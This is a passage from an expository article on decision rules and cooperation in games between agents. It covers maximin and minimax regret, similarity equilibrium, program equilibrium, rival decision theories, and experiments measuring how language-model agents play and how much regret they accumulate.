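3. Occasionally reset the aspiration, favouring values that led to high average payoffs in the past.
4. If the new value is no higher than the guaranteed payoff, play the maximin action until the next reset.

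A proof shows that SALT's long-run average payoff is very likely to be at least about the highest payoff a single action can guarantee, whatever its opponents do. This limits how much a patient defector can take from it. A maximin agent may be able to secure more by randomising. In random zero-sum games, SALT lost slightly on average to EXP3.

Designers may also disagree about how quickly aspirations should change. Napel (2002) simulated satisficers in a small ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Agents that adapted their aspirations slowly got more on average. Slow updating therefore helps an agent bargain as well as cooperate, and a designer who wants the larger share has a reason to make an agent adapt more slowly than its partner.

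*Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) uses aspiration-based learners to represent people who cooperate when others do. An AI planner tries to increase their cooperation through its own contributions.

Noisy payoffs are a harder problem for artificial agents. Once two cooperators' aspirations have settled near their average payoff, random variation will push each agent's payoff below its aspiration about half the time, and the simple rule will make it switch actions even though nothing has gone wrong. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work on aspiration-based learning assumed exact payoffs. The one exception it cites requires every agent to hold its action fixed during synchronised trial periods. The 2025 paper instead studies learning automata, which change the probability of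 each action gradually and so needn't abandon cooperation after one low payoff.

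## Does a shared rule matter more than shared payoffs?

Two satisficers often learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two no-regret learners end up defecting, although both pairs face the same payoffs. Results like this suggest the strong claim that the outcome between two agents depends on whether they share a decision rule, not on whether they share utilities. If that were true, a designer could give agents with conflicting goals the same rule and expect them to cooperate. To test the claim, one can vary the decision rule and the payoffs separately, holding the other fixed each time.

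### One change at a time

In the Stag Hunt, maximin and minimax regret lead to different actions. The table shows what happens when each hunter must choose an action without randomising. In every case, hunting stag yields a payoff of 10 or 0.

| First hunter's rule | Second hunter's rule | Value of a hare to each | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Minimax regret | 3, 3 | Stag, stag | 10, 10 |
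| Maximin | Maximin | 3, 3 | Hare, hare | 3, 3 |
| Minimax regret | Maximin | 3, 3 | Stag, hare | 0, 3 |
| Minimax regret | Minimax regret | 3, 6 | Stag, hare | 0, 6 |
| Minimax regret | Minimax regret | 6, 6 | Hare, hare | 6, 6 |

Neither a shared rule nor shared payoffs are enough to secure the stag. When a hare is worth 3 to both hunters, a shared rule gets them either 10 each or 3 each, depending on the rule, and a mismatch of rules leaves the regret minimiser with nothing. If both are regret minimisers but a hare is worth 6 to the second, the second switches to hare and the first gets nothing. The first hunter couldn't tell from this result whether its partner followed a different rule or just liked hare more.

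Some differences in payoffs don't change the outcome. If a hare is worth *h*, the largest possible regret is *h* for hunting stag and 10 − *h* for hunting hare, so a regret minimiser hunts stag whenever *h* is below 5. Two regret minimisers who value hares at 1 and 4 therefore both hunt stag. A maximin hunter takes the hare at any value above 0, so when both hunters use maximin, the shared rule determines the outcome across a wide range of payoffs, but that outcome is the worse equilibrium.

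Beliefs can override both a shared rule and shared payoffs. *Games with Different Decision Criteria* (Galeazzi, 2022) uses a Stag Hunt in which hunting stag pays 3 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 2. Each player thinks the probability that their partner hunts stag is at most 1/3. Stag is then worth at most 1 on average, so an expected-utility maximiser hunts hare. An ambiguity-averse agent also hunts hare, as does an agent that minimises its largest expected regret, which is 2 for stag and 1/3 for hare.

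### Averages over random games

A single game can make either the rule or the payoffs look decisive, so Galeazzi and Franke, in *Smart Representations*, averaged over 100,000 random symmetric games with two actions per player. Each agent had one of four utilities: its own payoff, the sum of both payoffs (altruistic), its own payoff minus the other's (competitive), or its negative regret. With each utility, some agents treated the other player's actions as equally likely and maximised expected utility, while others held no probabilities and applied maximin to their utilities. Applying maximin to an agent's own payoff gives ordinary maximin, and applying it to negative regret gives minimax regret. They scored every agent by its actual payoff, whatever its utility.

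These are the average payoffs when two agents of the same kind meet:

| What both agents care about | Both assume even odds | Both plan for the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 6.663 | 6.484 |
| Negative regret | 6.663 | 6.663 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 7.152 | 6.396 |
| Own payoff minus the other's | 5.496 | 5.496 |

For a pair that cares only about its own payoffs, switching from maximin to minimax regret or to assuming even odds adds 0.18 for each agent. When agents assume even odds, switching from competitive to altruistic utilities adds 1.66, about nine times as much. The partner's utilities matter just as much. A self-interested agent that assumes even odds averages 7.489 against an altruist that also assumes even odds and 5.829 against a competitive agent. If its partner is also self-interested, the agent's average changes by only 0.001 when that partner switches from assuming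 even odds to playing maximin.

Altruists are an exception, because they each lose 0.76 by planning for the worst case. If the total payoff is lowest when the agents choose different actions, both actions have the same worst case for an altruist, so it picks at random.

The 2015 version of the study appears to show the opposite pattern because two labels in its table are swapped. In that table, pairs labelled altruistic average about 5.5 and pairs labelled competitive about 7.1, and everyone does better against competitive agents than against altruists. The published table has almost the same numbers with the two labels exchanged in both rows and columns, and only the published labels make sense. Galeazzi and Franke also gave two sample sizes in 2015, 50,000 games in the text and 5,000 in the table's caption, but the discrepancy matters little because every average in the published table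 is within 0.05 of the earlier one.

### With two actions, minimax regret is a bet at even odds

Three entries in the table are exactly equal, and a short proof shows why. Call an agent's payoffs *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*:

| Own action | Other plays first action | Other plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| First | *w* | *x* |
| Second | *y* | *z* |

Let *A* = *w* − *y* and *B* = *x* − *z* be the first action's advantage against each of the other player's actions. The largest regrets of the two actions are

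$$R_1=\max(0,-A,-B),\qquad R_2=\max(0,A,B)$$

If *A* is positive and *B* negative, then *R*<sub>1</sub> is −*B* and *R*<sub>2</sub> is *A*, so the first action has the smaller maximum regret exactly when *A* + *B* is positive. The same holds with the signs reversed. In the remaining cases, unless *A* and *B* are both zero, one action is never worse than the other and sometimes better, so it has no regret and the higher average. Minimax regret therefore picks the first action exactly when

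$$A+B>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{w+x}{2}>\frac{y+z}{2}$$

An agent with a 50/50 belief chooses it under the same condition. If the two sides are equal, an agent using either rule is indifferent. The result applies only to agents that choose between two pure actions.

For self-interested agents, the simulation therefore compares only two distinct rules, maximin and even odds. Minimax regret is equivalent to even odds, so any gap between their results must be an artefact of the simulation. In the 2015 table these gaps reach 0.009, probably because the agents broke ties at random. Galeazzi and Franke concluded from gaps of 0.002 and 0.004 that regret minimisers and even-odds players could each invade a population of the other. The published version averages over the possible ways of breaking ties, and the gaps vanish.

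The equivalence ends once players have more actions. When Galeazzi and Franke gave players between two and ten actions, pairs of self-interested agents averaged 6.929 at even odds, 6.567 under minimax regret and 6.483 under maximin. Changing the rule therefore changes the average by up to 0.45, but switching from competitive to altruistic utilities at even odds still changes it by 1.98.

### Why utilities move payoffs further

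Algebra explains most of these averages. If an altruist assumes the other agent is equally likely to take either action, it values the first action at *w* + (*x* + *y*)/2 and the second at *z* + (*x* + *y*)/2, so it picks the first if *w* is larger than *z*. Two altruists therefore get the better of the two outcomes in which their actions match. A competitive agent picks the first action if *x* is larger than *y*. Two competitive agents also choose the same action, so they never receive *x* or *y*, and they average no more than a random draw.

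Galeazzi and Franke say that they drew payoffs as whole numbers from 0 to 10, which would give competitive pairs an average of 5. The reported averages, 5.496 for competitive pairs and 7.152 for altruists, instead fit draws from 1 to 10, where a single draw averages 5.5 and the larger of two averages 7.15. This discrepancy does not affect the comparisons between agents.

If payoffs are instead uniform between 0 and 1, the averages can be calculated exactly. A maximin player avoids the action with the lowest of the four payoffs, so a maximin pair averages the expected mean of the other three, which is 3/5. A pair that assumes even odds averages half the expected value of the larger of *w* + *x* and *y* + *z*, which is 37/60. Altruists at even odds average 2/3 and competitive agents 1/2. Switching between maximin and even odds therefore changes the average by 1/60, compared with 1/6 for switching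 between altruistic and competitive utilities.

That 1/60 is small partly because the two rules usually agree. In half of these random games one action is dominated, and both rules avoid it. They disagree in one game in six, when the highest and lowest payoffs belong to the same action and add up to more than the other two. The Stag Hunt is one such game, and two regret minimisers do far better in it than two maximin players.

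But some versions of Chicken are like this too. If going straight pays 9 when the other driver swerves, the largest regret is 6 for swerving and 2 for going straight. Two regret minimisers therefore go straight, crash and get nothing, while two maximin drivers swerve and get 3 each. Games of the two kinds are equally common in the simulation, so regret minimisers lose in one kind most of what they gain in the other.

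On average across this class of games, it also doesn't matter to a self-interested agent whether its partner shares its rule. Maximin and even-odds players look only at the two payoffs each action can give, not at which of the other player's actions leads to which payoff. Swapping *w* and *x* therefore gives an equally likely game in which both players act as before, so an agent that chooses the first action receives the mean of *w* and *x* on average, whatever its partner does. The partner's rule can still matter in individual games. A regret minimiser scores 10 points less with a maximin player than with another regret minimiser in the Stag Hunt, but 9 points more in the altered Chicken.

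The result depends on the mix of games. Only one random game in twelve is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents that mostly met in Stag Hunts would gain a great deal if they all minimised regret. The mix also favours an even-odds belief, because the partner is equally likely to choose either action across all the games. Galeazzi and Franke found the same ranking in one-person decisions with random states and two to ten options, where even odds averaged 6.661, minimax regret 6.318 and maximin 6.237. An agent can therefore benefit from a better rule even when it has no partner.

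### Which kinds of agent survive

Galeazzi and Franke were mainly interested in evolution, and they call a kind of agent evolutionarily stable if a few agents of another kind can't spread through a population of it. In 2015 they proved that if all four utility types plan for the worst case in random two-action games, regret minimisers are the only stable type. The published version proves that regret minimisers earn more than maximin players, whether the opponent is a regret minimiser or a maximin player, provided the payoffs are independent draws from a set of at least three values. A similar result holds for agents that have some idea of the probabilities, provided they consider a range of them and payoffs vary continuously.

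They then simulated replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of the population grows or shrinks depending on whether it earns more or less than the average. With all eight types present, only three survived: minimax-regret players, and even-odds players who cared about either payoffs or regret. These three act identically in two-action games, so their final shares depended only on their starting shares. Altruists died out even though pairs of them earn the most. At even odds, an altruist that meets a self-interested agent gets 6.331, while the self-interested agent gets 7.489.

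Adding rare mutations produced a more striking result. In a population with only payoff and regret types and a mutation rate of 0.001, almost every run ended with these shares:

| | Even odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about own payoff | 28.9% | 2.1% |
| Cares about regret | 39.8% | 28.9% |

Regret types make up more than two thirds of the population, but nearly 98 per cent of agents act exactly alike. Regret types are more common because they act the same after a mutation removes their probabilities, while agents that care about payoffs become maximin players and earn less. This is a real advantage for regret if agents sometimes lack probabilities, but it can be tiny. In the games with up to ten actions, Galeazzi and Franke gave both players an even-odds belief 98 per cent of the time and no probabilities otherwise. Regret was then the only stable type, and it earned about 0.002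 points per game more than agents that cared about payoffs.

The figures also do not show whether regret wins as a utility or as a decision rule. The article treats it as a utility, while Galeazzi (2017), in *Play Without Regret*, reports the same figures with regret as a decision rule and acknowledges that the behaviour fits either description. The large gap between altruistic and competitive agents is easier to classify as a difference in utility, because those agents disagree about which outcomes are better.

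### Rules that ignore the other player's incentives

None of the eight kinds of agent predicts what the other player will do from what the other player wants. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, make this idea precise. They call a rule strategic if it meets two conditions:

1. In at least some cases, changing only the other players' payoffs changes what the agent does.
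2. If an action is better than every other action whatever the others do in one game, and is dominated in another, the agent doesn't behave identically in both.

Maximin and minimax regret meet the second condition but fail the first, because they use only the agent's own payoffs. They still fail it when both agents use the same rule. Suppose both hunters minimise regret, and a hare is worth 3 to the first and 20 to the second. Hunting hare is then better for the second hunter whatever the first does. The first still hunts stag and gets nothing, even if it can see its partner's payoffs.

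Maximin can miss the gains from cooperation even when the other player has every reason to cooperate. Suppose a hare is worth −1 to the second hunter in a stag hunt. Hunting stag is then always that hunter's better action, and any sensible rule picks it. The first hunter, using maximin, still takes a hare for 3 because the worst case is hunting stag alone, although joining the hunt would bring 10.

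The first hunter could predict its partner's action by applying the shared rule to the partner's payoffs, and choose the best response. But it would then no longer be following the shared rule, even though its prediction assumes that its partner follows it. If both hunters did this, both predictions could be wrong.

Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that a rule meeting the second condition is nonstrategic exactly when an agent can follow it using only a single score for each outcome. The score must not encode extra information, for example by storing two players' payoffs in alternate digits of one number. For maximin and minimax regret, the score is the agent's own payoff.

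Altruists use the other player's payoffs but are still nonstrategic by this definition. Suppose one action always gives the altruist 3 and its partner 1, and the other always gives the altruist 1 and its partner 3. Every outcome totals 4, so the altruist behaves the same if the two actions swap payoffs, and it fails the second condition. The label fits altruists less well than it fits maximin players, because an altruist could predict its partner's action perfectly and choose whatever maximised the total, yet still fail the condition because it considers only the total.

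In some settings an agent loses little by looking only at its own payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs determine the other player's, so a maximin player needs no other information. The maximin player goes wrong by treating every game as if it were zero-sum. Many no-regret learners also use only their own payoffs, as Wright and Leyton-Brown note, but in repeated play they learn from the other player's moves. In a repeated stag hunt, a no-regret learner whose partner always hunts hare would eventually stop hunting stag, even without knowing how much the partner values a hare.

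Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that any finite combination of rules based on single scores is still nonstrategic, under a slightly stronger ban on smuggling. An agent that blends maximin, minimax regret and a preference for fair outcomes therefore still can't work out what its partner has reason to do.

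## When agents know that they share a decision rule

An agent that looks only at its own payoffs can still predict its partner if it knows that both follow the same rule, because it can use itself as a model. In a symmetric game, both agents face the same problem, so the partner will probably reach the same conclusion.

Sharing a rule without knowing it has no such effect. Two expected-utility maximisers in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect, because each gives the other's cooperation the same probability whichever action it is considering. If they know that they reason alike, that probability can depend on the action:

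$$V(a)=\sum_b p(b\mid a)\,u(a,b)$$

Here *p(b | a)* is the probability that the other player takes *b* given that the agent takes *a*. The agent still maximises expected utility, but calculates it with these conditional probabilities. Against an exact copy, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

When an agent knows it is playing with an exact copy of itself, it hardly matters which decision rule they share. Each action can lead to only one outcome, in which both agents take it, so the action's average payoff is also its worst. In a stag hunt, a maximin agent that knows this compares the payoff of 10 when both hunt stag with the payoff of 3 when both hunt hare, and it hunts stag, although it would hunt hare with a stranger.

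### Superrational players, Kantian players and readable programs

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in a 1983 magazine column. If a problem has one rational answer, all rational players will find it, so they need to compare only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike. Hofstadter asked each of twenty acquaintances to choose one action to play against all the others in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. The argument applies only if everyone reasons the same way, and these players did not. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, they would have earned $57 each.

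Software agents can know more easily than people that they share a decision rule. In *Cooperation without Communication* (1986), the AI researchers Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein judged the rationality of whole decision procedures instead of single actions. If every agent uses the same procedure, a designer can look for the one that works best when shared. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that procedure cooperates. Ginsberg used the term "common rationality" for the assumption that all agents use the same procedure.

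In the economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium (2010), no player would prefer everyone to scale their effort up or down by the same factor. The two risk-neutral robots that each push an object with an effort of 1/3, leaving some of the work to the other, are not in this equilibrium. Neither gains by changing its effort alone, but each would prefer both to push 20 per cent harder. At 0.4, the best they can do together, neither wants any further joint change. Roemer's players apply this test as a moral standard and needn't expect anyone to follow their example.

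In the program equilibrium setting, two people each submit a program to play for them. Each program can read the other's code before it acts, so it doesn't have to rely on assumptions about the other player. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the simplest cooperative program, which dates from the 1980s. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Once both people have submitted it, neither gains by switching, because the other person's program would defect against any different program. But even a harmless difference between the two programs' code leads to mutual defection.

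A more robust program cooperates outright with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The 1 per cent matters because two programs that always simulated each other would never finish. Suppose the other program cooperates with probability *q*. With the payoffs used here, it earns

$$2(0.01+0.99q)+(1-q)=1.02+0.98q$$

which is highest when it always cooperates. Two different programs can therefore cooperate with each other, as long as each responds to the other in this way.

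### Similarity equilibrium

Most agents are neither exact copies nor able to read each other's code. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend the argument to agents that are only partly alike. Their similarity score *b* is the probability that the other player would switch strategy too if the agent did. With two players, a shared strategy *s* is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative *s′*,

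$$u(s,s)\;\ge\; b\,u(s',s')+(1-b)\,u(s',s)$$

The right-hand side is the expected payoff from switching. The other player also switches with probability *b* and keeps *s* with probability 1 − *b*.

Suppose both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and one considers defecting. If the other follows, the defector gets 1, and otherwise it gets 3. Cooperation is therefore stable when

$$2\;\ge\; b+3(1-b)$$

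or when *b* is at least 1/2. Starting from mutual defection, a player that switches to cooperation expects 2*b*, so defection is stable only while *b* is at most 1/2. Above 1/2, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium, and below 1/2 mutual defection is. If mutual cooperation paid 5 and exploiting a cooperator paid 6, the threshold would fall to 1/5.

At *b* = 0 nobody follows a switch, and the definition reduces to a symmetric Nash equilibrium. At *b* = 1 everyone follows, so the players must use whichever shared strategy pays best. Kundu and colleagues also limit how far an equilibrium can fall short of that best shared strategy in between. With *n* players who are all equally similar, the shortfall for each is at most

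$$R\,(1-b^{\,n-1})$$

where *R* is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. The reason is that all the others join a switch with probability *b*<sup>n−1</sup>, and if they don't, the switcher gets at most *R* less than if they had. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with *b* at 0.9, the bound is 0.3 points, although the actual shortfall is zero.

Similarity also helps in the other two games. In the Stag Hunt, a hare hunter who switches to stag expects a payoff of 10*b*, so mutual hare hunting stops being an equilibrium once *b* passes 0.3. Mutual stag hunting is an equilibrium for every *b*. In Chicken, each driver swerves with probability (2 + 4*b*)/(3 + 3*b*), which rises from 2/3 at *b* = 0 to 1 at *b* = 1. At *b* = 1/2, each swerves with probability 8/9 and gets an average payoff of 2.96, compared with 8/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

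Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a similarity equilibrium does not always exist. In the Traveler's Dilemma with claims from 2 to 100 and a bonus of 2, a traveller who raises a shared claim of 2 to 100 expects 100*b* instead of 2, so claiming 2 is stable only while *b* is at most 0.02. A traveller who undercuts a shared claim by a dollar expects to gain 1 − 2*b*, so no higher claim is stable while *b* is below 1/2. Between 0.02 and 1/2 there is no equilibrium, even if the travellers can randomise. Kundu and colleagues also construct a game with three actions that has no equilibrium for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that uses this reasoning may therefore have no stable strategy.

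In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *b* measures how much more likely the other player is to cooperate when the agent cooperates than when it defects. This differs from the rate at which the two make the same choice. Two agents that always defect agree every time, but this doesn't show that either would cooperate if the other did. The difference in likelihood must be at least 1/2. If each agent cooperates half the time overall, they must make the same choice in at least 75 per cent of cases to reach it.

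### Learning how alike the other agent is

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an agent that estimates for itself how similar it is to other agents. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and updates them on what it observes. Their "embedded" agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include its own behaviour, so its own actions are also evidence about which universe it is in. Under each hypothesis, the players choose independently in every round. The link between their actions comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

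In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation can't make them cooperate. Each starts with a probability *α* that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise, it treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a pool of possible policies. Let *m* be the probability that a policy from this pool would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability of facing a copy is

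$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m}$$

With *α* at 0.2, the probability of a copy starts at 0.2 and the agents defect. The longer they match, the less likely it is that two unrelated policies would have matched, so the probability of a copy rises. It is 0.56 when *m* has fallen to 0.2. The agents start cooperating once it passes 1/2, the same threshold as for *b*, and continue to cooperate. If policies that defect forever make up a quarter or more of the pool, the probability never passes 1/2 and the agents defect forever.

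The outcome thus depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high *α* because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, and simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. This argument is a reasonable starting point for copies of one program, but it gives weaker support for trusting an unfamiliar agent whose developer had a reason to make it different.

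Beliefs about actions that an agent never takes are also hard to correct. Two agents that always cooperate can each believe that if it defected, the other would too. Nothing they observe contradicts this, even if their policies are unrelated. The first equilibrium that Meulemans and colleagues define requires beliefs to match only what happens, so it permits cooperation based on a mistaken belief. In their second, the embedded equilibrium, all players have the same externally specified probabilities for how their policies might be related. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, apply the embedded equilibrium to agents built on large pretrained models.

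### Correlation is not influence

A causal decision theorist accepts the case for designing readable programs but rejects the rest of this reasoning. The two agents choose separately, so nothing one does can change what the other does, and defecting still earns a point more whatever the partner does. Shared code may explain why the choices match, but that code was in place before either agent began to deliberate. Cooperating because it is a sign that the partner will cooperate is like avoiding the doctor because people who see doctors are more often ill, which does nothing to prevent illness.

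The objection applies even to exact copies. Two causal reasoners who know they are copies expect each other to defect, so both defect and get 1 each. They can agree that two cooperators would have done better, but reply that neither of them could choose for both. Since the other defected, each would have got one point less by cooperating. Kundu and colleagues accept that a causal decision theorist who sees similarity as only a correlation won't cooperate at any similarity score. They offer their equilibrium mainly as a description of how AI agents choose, and leave open whether an ideally rational agent should choose that way.

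An evidential decision theorist answers that an agent facing an exact copy can't get 3 or 0, so an argument that relies on those outcomes shouldn't decide the matter. An agent should use all its evidence, including its own choice, which is evidence about the partner. The doctor comparison fails because patients already know their symptoms and learn nothing more about their health from deciding to make an appointment. Two copies, however, share the reasoning that produces the choice, so an agent may have no earlier evidence as informative as the choice itself.

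Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, gives agents another reason to cooperate. The agent treats its choice as the output of a function and picks the output with the best results wherever that function runs. Two copies run the same function, so their outputs match, just as two working calculators both show 56 for 7 × 8. This connection is logical and doesn't depend on statistics about past behaviour. If two unrelated programs tend to match because a hidden random number affects both, an evidential agent may count that correlation as a reason to cooperate, but a functional agent does not, because the programs compute different things. The functional argument is strongest for exact copies. For agents that are 80 per cent similar, it needs an account of what one program would do if a different program gave another output, and Yudkowsky and Soares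 had no general theory of this.

Conitzer and Oesterheld note that philosophers have disputed the causal and evidential answers since Robert Nozick set out the conflict in 1969, and that there is little literature on how to build a learning agent that follows either theory. Some common learning algorithms behave more like causal reasoners, while other training methods produce evidential behaviour. Two agents with the same training may therefore still defect against each other if they learned to treat their choices as independent.

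### Choosing a policy instead of an action

A designer can avoid this dispute by deciding, before the game starts, how the agent will respond to evidence of similarity. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models two designers who each submit a policy. Each policy then sees a noisy number that measures how different the two policies are. In the simplest version, this number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and a policy cooperates if the number is no higher than its own threshold.

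If both designers choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one designer lowers its threshold to 0.9. Its agent is now stricter and sees a larger difference, so it defects 20 per cent of the time. The other agent also sees the larger difference and defects 10 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first designer gains 0.2 points from its own agent's defections and loses 0.2 from the other's, so it breaks even. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 points and exploiting a cooperator were worth 4, it would lose 0.1. A causal decision theorist can accept this calculation, because the submitted policy affects what the other agent sees.

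Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is any shared threshold between 0 and 1. With a suitable measure of difference, designers can make any outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it down to. For example, one agent might always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues study a class of symmetric games that includes this Prisoner's Dilemma. They show that if some equilibrium is at least as good for both players as every other, it pays them equally, provided the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for copies and reveals little when it is high.

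Such policies are harder to learn. Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks started from random policies and took turns learning to respond to each other, and all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. Cooperating only with similar agents has no advantage until the partner does the same. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

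### Unequal players, larger groups and false signals

Similarity equilibrium assumes a symmetric game, in which "the same strategy" means the same thing for every player. In an asymmetric game, agents that agree to act alike can still disagree about what that means. Suppose the disutility of effort is four times as high for the second robot as for the first. If the robots consider scaling both pushes by the same factor, as in Roemer's original test, they settle on pushes of about 0.46 and 0.23. If they consider adding the same amount to both, they settle on about 0.57 and 0.14. In each case, no other pair of pushes would make both robots better off, but the first robot prefers the first pair and the second robot prefers the second.

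In some symmetric games, acting alike is a handicap. In Tennenholtz's example with a fast and a slow network line, two agents average 0.9 if they take different lines. Exact copies that randomise separately use the same probabilities but can't coordinate on different lines, so they average at most about 0.68, only slightly more than the 0.67 they get in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

Larger groups need more similarity for cooperation to be worthwhile. In a public goods game, each player can contribute one unit, and the group multiplies the total by 1.5 and divides it equally. With three players, each contributed unit returns half a unit to every player, so contributing is worthwhile if the similarity *b* is at least 1/2. With ten players, each unit returns only 0.15 to every player, and *b* must be at least 0.63. The general bound on losses weakens faster as the group grows: at *b* = 0.9, it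 allows a shortfall of 10 per cent of the payoff range with two players and 61 per cent with ten.

False signals can make cooperation unsafe even between two players. Suppose honest partners have a similarity score of 0.9, but some agents forge that score and always defect. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worthwhile if 0.9 times the share of honest partners is at least 1/2, so an agent can tolerate up to about 44 per cent forgers. But a forger gets 3 from every cooperator it meets, while two cooperators get 2 each, so agents have an incentive to forge the score until there are too many forgers for cooperation to be worthwhile.

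A genuine score can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Agreement on exam questions, for example, may reveal little about whether two agents would cooperate. Kundu and colleagues warn that a score without evidence about strategic behaviour may be just "a persuasive label". Programs that compare their full source code don't need such a score, but each must be sure that the code it reads is the code the other agent will run.

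## Which decision rules language-model agents follow

A language model's decision rule comes from its training, so nobody can read it in the source code. Researchers infer the rule from the model's choices or from the reasoning it writes before choosing.

### Games that tell the rules apart

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most common test, but it can't distinguish between rules that avoid dominated actions, since they all lead to defection. Other games distinguish these rules better. The table shows the action each rule prescribes when the agent must pick a single action.

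| Game | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected utility with a uniform belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Stag Hunt (stag 10 or 0, hare 3) | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| The same hunt with a trap that pays 0 or 8 | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| Traveler's Dilemma with a bonus of 2 | 2 | Any claim from 96 to 100 (97 after a second round of the rule) | 96 or 97 |

The two hunts together distinguish all three rules. Choosing hare in the second hunt would also rule out expected-utility maximisation under any single belief, because whatever the chance that the partner hunts stag, either stag or trap is worth at least 4.4 on average, while hare is worth only 3. The Traveler's Dilemma distinguishes minimax regret from maximin, but not maximin from equilibrium play, because both lead to a claim of 2.

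Large studies of language models seldom report choices in a form that shows which decision rule the models follow. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including two Stag Hunts and two versions of Chicken but not the Traveler's Dilemma. Its headline coordination score pools the Stag Hunts with other games, so it doesn't show how often a model hunted stag. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) measured how far play was from the nearest Nash equilibrium. In its Stag Hunt, all four models were almost exactly at an equilibrium when they answered without reasoning first. But the measure is zero whether both players hunt stag or both hunt hare, so it doesn't show which equilibrium the models were near.

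### Measured regret

Regret in repeated games is easier to test, because an observer can calculate it from the moves without knowing the rule behind them. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured it for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, all now more than two years old. The settings included six standard two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and random games with three or four players. In each round, the model was shown the loss that every action would have brought in earlier rounds, and it chose probabilities for its next action. The prompt contained no instruction to minimise regret. In most settings, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for a no-regret learner.

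In a 500-round test on random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power of 0.85, compared with 0.6 for a standard no-regret algorithm. If those trends continued, halving the average regret would take GPT-4o about a hundred times as many rounds and the algorithm about six times as many.

Park and colleagues also found two simple cases in which they could not show that GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo kept regret low. In one, the better choice alternated between two actions, with some noise in the losses. In the other, the experimenters waited for the model to state its probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. Such an opponent defeats every deterministic learner, and only an agent that stays close to 50/50 avoids regret against it. GPT-4 kept regret low when the actions alternated without noise, because it detected the pattern.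 Its low regret elsewhere may therefore also come from detecting patterns, which fails against an opponent that sets out to defeat it.

To fix the failures, Park and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to reduce regret directly. This method needs no labels for the best actions. The trained networks kept regret low in both failure cases. Park and colleagues also proved that training a single-layer network this way can produce a known no-regret algorithm.

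Later models have also done badly against a predictable opponent. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including o1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the two players' points add up to 4 in every round. The maximin strategy is to choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, which guarantees an average of 2 points per round. One bot repeated its move after a loss, and after a win switched to the move it had just beaten. People finished about 25 points ahead of this bot on average, while the models finished about 16 points behind, so they earned less than maximin guarantees. Against a second bot, which repeated winning moves, the models did better than people.

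### Showing agents their regret

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) reports an experiment in which 18 copies of GPT-4o chose routes through a road network for 40 rounds. Each of two routes had one leg with a fixed cost of 210 and one whose cost to each driver was 10 times the number of drivers on it. With nine drivers on each route, each driver's total cost was 300. A second game added a bridge that let drivers take both variable-cost legs and avoid the fixed-cost ones. A variable-cost leg costs at most 180, with all 18 drivers on it, so taking the bridge saves a driver at least 30 whatever the others do. The original routes are therefore dominated, but when everyone takes the bridge, each driver's total cost is 360.

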